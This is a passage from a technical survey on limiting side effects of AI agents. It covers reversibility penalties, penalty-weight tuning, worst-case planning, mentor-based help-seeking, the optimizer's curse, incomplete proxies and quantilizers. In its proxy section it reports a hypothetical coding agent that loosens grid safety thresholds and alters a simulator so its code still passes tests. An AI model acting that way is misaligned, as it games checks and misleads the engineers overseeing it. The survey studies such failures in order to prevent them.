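Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, warn that such a network may misclassify a reversible action as irreversible if the agent rarely goes back. They instead estimate Φ, the probability that the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps, and subtract λ × (1 − Φ) from the reward. An action from which the agent returns 90% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.1λ. If a result looks much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back where it was.

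In a small environment where an agent walks beside a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Most of the benefit came from undoing bad steps, which is easy in a simulation, but a deletion without a backup can't be undone. Sorstkins and colleagues also used tables of values instead of networks. A fall already lowers the agent's score in this environment, so the result gives little evidence about side effects that the reward ignores. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* is closer to AUP, but takes its Q-values from imagined situations.

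### Choosing the penalty weight

It is hard to compare weights when both performance and side effects change. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* combines them in one formula:

score = 75 × (share of task completed) + 25 × (1 − steps/1,000) − 200 × (side effects)

An agent that does nothing scores about 0, and a near-perfect one scores about 100. The table shows the scores this formula gives for Wainwright and Eckersley's averages, counting only damage to green patterns.

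| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, static board | −21 | −19 | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Remove cells, static board | 26 | 33 | 36 | 24 | 31 |
| Create cells, with spawners | −15 | −15 | −24 | −12 | – |
| Remove cells, with spawners | 23 | 7 | 2 | −1 | – |

The best penalty weight is about 1 on static boards. On boards with spawners, it is 0 for removing cells and 1.5 for creating them, but the higher weight is best only because the agent has almost stopped doing the task. In both creation tasks, every agent does worse than one that does nothing.

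Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a finer search on the removal task with spawners. Below about 0.35, the exact penalty weight λ made little difference. Above that, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell only at still higher weights, so the weights in between gave poor results on both. A designer who lowers λ in small steps may therefore not find a good value.

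The penalty weight λ in AUP had a similar upper limit. Turner and colleagues chose AUP's settings on the easy creation task and used them on all four tasks, with a final λ of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. These values are not comparable with the weights in the table, which multiply a count of changed cells instead of a difference in Q-values. Lindner and colleagues note that λ often has to convert units as well as express how much safety matters. The task reward also has to be strong enough to keep the agent working. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty alone ended with a success rate of zero in every run.

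Much recent work avoids choosing λ directly. The designer sets a limit on some cost, such as the number of collisions per episode, and the training algorithm raises λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, counts an agent as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25. *HASARD* (2025), which uses visual game environments, shows why a limit is useful. A fixed λ worked well in one environment, but results varied widely with its value, and even extensive tuning could not make the agent meet a chosen limit.

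*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why automatic adjustment can be unstable. If the limit is d and the agent's current average cost is c, the algorithm looks for the λ that minimises λ × (d − c). This is the largest λ allowed if c is even slightly above d, and 0 if c is slightly below d. A small change in behaviour can therefore switch the penalty fully on or off. In practice, algorithms change λ gradually, but the adjustment may then lag behind the agent's behaviour. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced these swings with a technique from control engineering and cut violations by up to 74%. Overman and Bayati's proposed adjustment during use keeps the rate of bad outcomes near a level that the user chooses.

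Even these methods may need tuning for each environment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed values of the weight λ, from 0.3 to 1,000, in each environment to find the highest one that didn't lose too much reward. In one driving task, none of the eight kept the reward high enough, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest.

A limit also requires a measurable quantity. Designers can count collisions, but impact penalties are meant for harms that nobody has listed. Designers could limit AUP's penalty instead, but they would have to decide how large a change in Q-values to allow without knowing how much damage that change represents.

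## Planning for the worst plausible case and asking for help

Worst-case planning requires someone to decide which cases are plausible, and that decision can affect the agent's behaviour as much as the choice of weight in an impact penalty does. Some agents can also ask a person what to do when every option looks bad in some plausible case.

### The worst case over a set of models

*Maximin* is another name for worst-case planning, since the agent maximises its minimum value. In the disk-space example it compared single outcomes, and so rejected deletion however unlikely an only copy was. A milder version compares whole models, each with its own probabilities. If M is the set of plausible models, the value of action a is

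V(a) = min over m in M of E_m[u(a)]

where E_m[u(a)] is the action's expected utility according to model m. Suppose the agent has three models, in which the chance of an only copy is 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Deletion is worth 9.9, 9 and 5 in these models, so its maximin value is 5 and the agent archives the folder for 8. If the designer drops the 5% model, deletion has a maximin value of 9 and the agent deletes. The choice depends entirely on whether the list includes a model in which the chance is above 2%.

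The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a softer rule without this sharp boundary. The agent starts from its best model m and considers every other probability distribution p, with a penalty that grows with the distance between p and m:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + θ × R(p‖m) }

R(p‖m) is the *relative entropy*, the average of ln(p/m) when p is true. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The number θ expresses how far the agent trusts its model. Suppose the best model gives a 1% chance of an only copy:

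| θ | Chance of an only copy in the least favourable p | Value of deletion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1% | 9 | delete |
| 100 | 2.7% | 8.3 | delete |
| 50 | 6.9% | 6.9 | archive |
| 20 | 60% | −8.1 | archive |
| near 0 | near 100% | near −90 | archive |

At θ = 50, raising the chance to 6.9% lowers the expected utility of deletion to 3.1, and the distance term adds back 3.8. The minimum is −θ × ln E_m[exp(−u/θ)], so with one model this rule ranks actions exactly as constant absolute risk aversion does with α = 1/θ.

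Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the two rules for someone who has several models and fears that none of them is correct:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + θ × min over m in M of R(p‖m) }

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive this formula from axioms. One action is safely better than another if it has the higher softened value under every model in M. This leaves many pairs of actions unranked, and the formula ranks the rest cautiously. With the three models above and θ = 50, deletion is worth −3.9 instead of 5. As θ becomes very large, only the listed models count and the rule becomes maximin again. They describe the extra distributions as a "protective belt" around the models.

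### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent can also apply maximin to a set of possible objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't mention it. When the robot encounters lava, her reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive through it.

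Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w is the true reward, then

P(written reward given w) is proportional to exp(b × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

where b expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. The value of lava makes no difference to behaviour on maps without lava, so Alice's reward is no evidence for or against any particular value. An exact calculation would have to compare her reward with every other reward she might have written and solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it, either by sampling alternative rewards or by treating the written reward as b demonstrations of good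 behaviour.

A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still drive into it. Suppose a shortcut across one lava cell saves 3 points, and lava could be worth −8, 0 or 8 with equal probability. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. The shortcut then scores 3 − 8 = −5, so the robot goes around.

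In tests, finding the worst reward separately at each step worked better than finding it once for the whole path. With a single worst reward per path, one sampled reward has to supply the worst case for every kind of terrain at once. The robot also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which option looks worst. Comparing each state with the average behaviour in training gave the best results.

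The test maps were 5% lava. When lava had its own feature, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided it, while a robot that took the reward literally often did not. The first robot also avoided cells that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. In a harder version, each cell produced 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. Inverse reward design worked about as well there when Alice fitted her reward to those raw numbers. Both kinds of robot did much worse when she first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could then mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the training behaviour followed the classifier's labels, which made it harder to infer a reward from the raw numbers.

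The robot could therefore avoid a hazard that nobody had named, provided that its observations distinguished the hazard from familiar ground. The method also requires that the rewards it considers from the start include one close to the true reward. The robot avoids good surprises for the same reason as bad ones, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to fixing this.

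### Pessimism about how the world works

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply maximin to models of the world. Their agent assigns a probability to every model in an infinite list and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. A higher β includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

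Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

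Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ be the true world and E any event that a fast enough program could recognise from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Now let μ_E be a world that is identical to μ until E happens, after which every reward is 0. Until then the two worlds make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the plausible models and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something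 else or defers. The probability that it never causes E before the mentor has done so is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the probability that the agent gives μ_E at the start. If this is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise the probability of both worlds and make the requirement easier to meet.

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. But the theorem protects only against events that haven't happened before, so it no longer covers deleting folders in general once the mentor has deleted one. Deleting a folder that has no copy may still be unprecedented, but the agent can distinguish this from other deletions only if its history shows which folders have copies. If the mentor checked for copies by telephone and left no record, the agent can't tell the difference. The agent is also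 an idealisation, because its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

A practical form of pessimism is common in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try actions for itself. Its estimates of the value of actions that are rare in the record may be badly wrong, and if it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick overestimated ones. Many algorithms therefore lower the estimates for rare actions, or train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates.

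Suppose a record contains 400 archived folders with an average value of 8 and 4 deleted folders with an average of 10. If the agent subtracts 10/√n from the average for an action with n examples, archiving scores 7.5 and deletion scores 5. The agent therefore archives, even though no deletion in the record went wrong and it has no concept of a folder being the only copy. If the record held 400 harmless deletions instead of 4, deletion would score 9.5 and the agent would delete.

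### When to ask

Suppose the disk-space agent can ask the folder's owner whether other copies of the files exist, and asking reduces the value of the outcome by c. The agent then deletes the files if other copies exist and archives them if not, which is worth 10 − 2q − c on average, where q is the chance that no other copies exist. Asking is better than archiving without asking if c is below 2 × (1 − q), and better than deleting without asking if c is below 98q. At q = 0.05, the agent should ask if c is less than 1.9. But if the agent's model leaves out the possibility that no other copies exist, it will calculate no benefit from asking, so it needs some other reason to ask.

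In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm) in that round. The agent never observes this payoff. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance.

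The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be perfect. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalisation*, meaning that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in x′, its payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if an owner approved deleting one folder of duplicate holiday photos, deleting a similar folder should be nearly as safe.

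These assumptions are not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help in a share of steps falling towards zero has regret approaching 1. Even with a perfectly safe mentor, it is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in another. The agent therefore has to guess in every region where it has never asked.

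The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent learns to predict the mentor from occasional random questions. It also asks whenever the action it is about to take has no precedent close enough, meaning no similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. The predictions make mistakes rare, and the precedents keep each mistake small. If n numbers describe a situation, then apart from constants and logarithms the bounds are

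regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help therefore both go to zero as T grows. Halving the bound on that share takes 64 times as many rounds when n = 1 and about 4.4 trillion times as many when n = 10. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent with ten-number descriptions will soon work without help.

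### Mistakes that change what comes next

The 2024 result compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count the harm the agent does by steering into a worse sequence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. Its agent's actions determine which states it reaches, and nobody ever resets it. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this is difficult. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can only find out which is which by making a choice it can't undo.

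Plaut and colleagues now run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent loses almost T points. They prove that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also does nearly as well as the mentor under this comparison, with a regret of at most T + 1 times its earlier regret. The new bounds on regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question now takes 16 times as many rounds with n = 1 and about 4.2 million times as many with n = 10. They say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

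Asking for help at the right moment is difficult partly because the agent must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies asking for help in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin is always at the far right, and the agent learns to go there. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent ignores it. To know when to ask, the agent would have to notice that the coin's position is new, although the coin itself is familiar.

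The mentor may not stay reliable either. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that people's performance changes with fatigue and cognitive biases. An owner who has approved two hundred deletions might approve the next without looking. Mou and colleagues' system uses the expert's recent record to decide when to defer, and it adapted better than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. But the system needs feedback on whether the expert was right, which may come too late to save a wrongly deleted file.

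### Harms that no listed model contains

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it covers only the listed models. This is why it did not protect an only copy that the disk-space agent had never considered.

The softer rule has the same weakness. Relative entropy is infinite when p gives some probability to an outcome that m gives none, so the agent never considers such a p. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues build this property into all the *divergences*, or measures of distance, that they use. Their approach therefore protects against wrong probabilities but not against missing outcomes. If the agent's model assigned even a one-in-a-million chance to only copies, the agent would archive once θ was below about 8.

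One reply is to make the list so long that very little is missing. Cohen and Hutter's list can include every world that a computer program could simulate, including one where disaster follows the first deletion, whether or not anyone has thought of a reason. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this reply with a simpler agent that maximises expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

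A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this, because the expected value is then at most 1 − 1,001 × 0.002 = −1.002. The agent assigns a higher probability to such a disaster when a short program could identify the present moment as the first of its kind. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant and K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, so each extra bit doubles the L required.

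This also fills a gap in Grant and Quiggin's axioms, which rank an act last if it is open to bad surprises but don't specify which possible surprises to dismiss. Here, the agent takes a possible surprise more seriously the simpler its trigger is to describe. But simplicity is a questionable guide to danger. "The first deletion on a Tuesday" is easy to describe and probably harmless, while deleting the one configuration file that a payroll program needs is harmful but may take long to describe.

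The agent can also ask the mentor for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar, which doesn't require it to imagine any particular harm. The mentor doesn't need to recognise every dangerous action either, as long as the mentor's own actions are safe. But the agent must be able to tell that the situation is unfamiliar. In the earlier compression example, the agent's model recorded only whether files opened. A folder of a photographer's originals would look the same to the agent as folders the mentor had already compressed, so it would compress the originals without asking.

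Both approaches therefore help with harms that nobody foresaw, but only if the agent's observations distinguish the dangerous situation from safe ones. Designers can make this more likely by letting the agent judge familiarity from detailed observations instead of a few labels. However, more detail increases n in Plaut and colleagues' bounds, so the agent may need to ask more questions.

### The cost in inaction

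An agent that treats all novelty as dangerous also misses good novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism, planning for the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

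Relying on a mentor also takes up the mentor's time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which a mentor is in charge goes to zero, but it falls slowly under their schedule for learning from mentors. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule alone puts a mentor in charge of about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

If no mentor is available, the agent can only act or abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that earns 0 when it abstains and at most 1 when it acts, with no limit on how much it can lose. It learns nothing about an action by abstaining. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only in situations close to familiar ones, and it allows a greater distance when it has more rounds.

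This fails when every situation is far from familiar ones. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 such situations, and acting either gains 1 every time or loses 999 every time. The agent could find out which by acting once, but it might lose 999. If it always abstains, it might miss a total gain of 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a low average regret in such cases, and recommend always abstaining.

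*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for programs that classify a series of T inputs, some of which an adversary may have corrupted. For any α between 0 and 1, there are series on which a program must either make on the order of T^α errors or abstain needlessly on the order of T^(1−α) times. Ignoring constants, a program that makes fewer than 10 errors on 10,000 inputs may have to abstain needlessly about 1,000 times.

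These losses depend on what the agent does when it holds back. The disk-space agent loses 2 points per false alarm if it can archive the folder, and 10 if it can only leave the folder alone.

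## Limiting how hard an incomplete objective is optimised

An agent that compares more actions is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that its objective overrates. When wiping every folder was added to the disk-space agent's options, with a modelled value of 50, a maximiser was certain to choose it. Designers can reduce this problem by correcting the scores, or by limiting how far the agent may move from behaviour that people already trust.

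### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the disk-space agent can archive the folder, which it knows is worth 8, or run a clean-up script from the internet. Every script is worth 5, but the agent has to estimate this from a quick test whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 4. With one script, the estimate exceeds 8 about 23% of the time, and the agent wrongly runs the script. With ten, at least one estimate exceeds 8 about 92% of the time. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent nearly always chooses badly because it acts on the highest one.

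Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The table shows how far, on average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value when all options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The figure for 30 options comes from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

| Number of options | Average overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
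|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

With ten scripts, the highest estimate averages 5 + 1.54 × 4 = 11.2, so the agent gets on average 6.2 less than it expected.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers unequal options too. Let i be the option the agent chooses and j the one that is truly best. Option i has at least as high an estimate as j, and at most as high a true value, so

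estimate of i − true value of i ≥ estimate of j − true value of j

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

The optimiser's curse weakens when the options differ clearly. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the agent picks the best one 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper had understated the curse, for example by giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

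Errors that all the options share also weaken the curse, since they don't make any one option stand out. But if a test overrates every script by the same amount, the scripts can still look better than archiving.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the agent would have expected without the test. Suppose the agent knows from experience that scripts are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

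corrected estimate = 5 + 2²/(2² + 4²) × (estimate − 5)

The fraction is 0.2, so an estimate of 11.2 shrinks to about 6.2 and the agent archives the folder. It would run a script only if the estimate exceeded 20. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that, on average, an agent using corrected estimates isn't disappointed and chooses at least as well as one using the raw estimates. Both results require the agent's prior expectations to be right.

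An agent can sometimes derive those expectations from the estimates themselves. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. One is known to hold exactly 50, and the labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels range from 36 to 60, but each of the nine boxes holds 45. The variance of the labels is about 72, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so only about 7% of the variation seems to reflect real differences between the boxes. The labels average 48.6, and keeping only about 7% of the gap between 60 and this average gives an estimate of 49.4 for the box labelled 60, so the box with 50 is the better choice.

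Shrinking the estimates changes the choice here because some are more reliable than others. If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, shrinking lowers the high ones without changing their order. Shrinking also treats errors as random. An agent that has never considered that something it deletes might be the only copy overrates deletion every time, and it won't correct this unless its experience includes deletions that went wrong.

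### Proxies that leave out something people care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent whose objective omits part of what people want. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but a limited resource prevents all of them from increasing indefinitely. The agent's proxy objective includes only J < L of these attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

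Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention means that the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, but measuring engagement or diversity is costly, and measuring well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with little revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0:

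| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises at first and ends below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of a proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

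Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, eventually brings utility down to or below any level u, however low. First, for every u, no attribute can grow or shrink without limit among the states that the resource allows and that are at least as good as u. Second, some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the first condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the agent can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

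The condition holds when returns diminish, so that each further gain in revenue is worth less relative to the resource it uses. It fails if utility is s₁ + s₂ and the resource limit is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10. An agent that counts only s₁ can keep raising s₁ forever by lowering s₂, while the total stays at 10.

The theorem doesn't rule out gains from limited optimisation. In the example, true utility rises from 16 to 20 before it falls, so an agent that stopped early enough would have helped. The theorem also requires the omitted attributes to compete with the others for a resource. Grant and Quiggin's theorem covers the opposite case, in which the agent's action doesn't affect what its model omits.

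A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding things the real objective doesn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy adds a small reward for an *instrumental goal*, something useful only as a step towards the real goal. The best policy under this proxy stays at the instrumental goal forever, because an agent that reaches the real goal then spends a long time in a state that earns little reward.

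### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

If the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, the designer can define the proxy as true utility with those attributes held constant. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard this as a theoretical justification for avoiding impact.

In the recommendation example, though, this guarantee brings no improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7 each, only 2 of the 100 units are left for revenue and engagement, and their current values of 1 each are already the best possible. The agent therefore leaves the site as it is, with a utility of 16, when 20 is possible.

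People can do better by changing the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the agent trade the attribute that currently adds the most utility per unit of resource against the one that adds the least, with everything else held fixed. In the example, the agent first trades revenue against diversity until both are 5, which raises utility to 18. It then does the same with engagement and well-being, which raises utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best possible state if utility and the resource limit have suitable shapes.

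But the designers must know which attributes matter most at each stage, and the agent must hold the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Interaction protects people less without this restriction. In the worst case, the agent destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and people can guarantee that they lose nothing only by switching it off immediately.

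### How much a safe proxy must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum for how detailed a very capable agent's objective would need to be to avoid these problems. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Engineers could forbid both changes if they thought of them, but the researchers argue that there are too many such failures to list in advance.

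Their theorem gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

V is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. The number v is the average true reward of an agent that maximises an objective unrelated to what people want, plus half the standard deviation. D is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. D is large when v is close to 0. The number p is an upper limit on the average chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome it aims for.

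The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome first among whichever ones turn out to be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, naming one safe outcome isn't enough, and the proxy needs something like a contingency plan with a million entries.

With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the limit is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than a typical training set. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of entries. For D to reach one terabyte with V = 0.5, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Marklund and colleagues don't estimate v, but they give informal reasons to expect it to be very small, such as that a superintelligent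 robot with a random goal would probably rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy, that the true reward is independent of what is attainable, and that each outcome's reward is independent of every other's. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because it implies that learning one blackout is bad gives no evidence about the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay small because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. That seems plausible for narrow groups. But if one group contained every outcome in which the owner can still recover all their files, a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and 1/p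 would be close to 1.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and degree of optimisation does better than an agent given no information, provided that the best policies available to such an agent sometimes differ in true value. The proof doesn't give a method for finding that degree of optimisation.

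### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting optimisation with a *quantilizer*. The designer provides a *base distribution* of actions that people trust, such as those a human administrator might take, each with its usual frequency. The agent ranks these actions by its proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 1, it imitates the administrator. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to choosing whichever of the administrator's possible actions scores highest on the proxy.

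Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have a probability of 0, and those inside it have their probability divided by q. (An action on the boundary may be only partly included.) For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

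Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 100 times when q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden cost is. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, no strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score on the proxy.

Suppose administrators wipe the whole disk by mistake in one job out of 100,000, with a hidden loss of 10,000. The modelled values of their other actions are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

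| Agent | Chance of wiping the disk | Average modelled value | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.001% | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.002% | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.01% | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| q = 0.01 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | about 0 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 50 | 10,000 | −9,950 |

The best q is about 0.14, but a designer who doesn't know the hidden cost can't calculate this.

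Quantilizers can help even when the agent's model leaves out the harm, as when the disk-space agent ruined the photographs by compressing them. If administrators compress a folder in one job out of 200, an agent with q = 0.1 does so at most 5% of the time, whatever their reasons for avoiding it. The base distribution therefore contains information missing from the agent's model about the harm. This works less well if administrators often compress other folders that the agent can't tell apart from the photographer's.

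MIRI also argues that quantilizers avoid a weakness of satisficers. A satisficer might reach its threshold by building a maximiser, whereas a quantilizer will rarely do this if building one is rare in the base distribution.

### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound is useless if the base distribution is already too dangerous. If administrators caused a disaster in 1% of jobs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time without violating the bound. The same problem arises when people almost never succeed at the task. If one attempt in a million works, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, which could also increase hidden harm a millionfold.

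The risk also compounds when an agent quantilises repeatedly. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, the agent can make a harmful ten-step plan 10 billion times more likely than in the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by quantilising once over whole plans, but then needs a trusted distribution over them.

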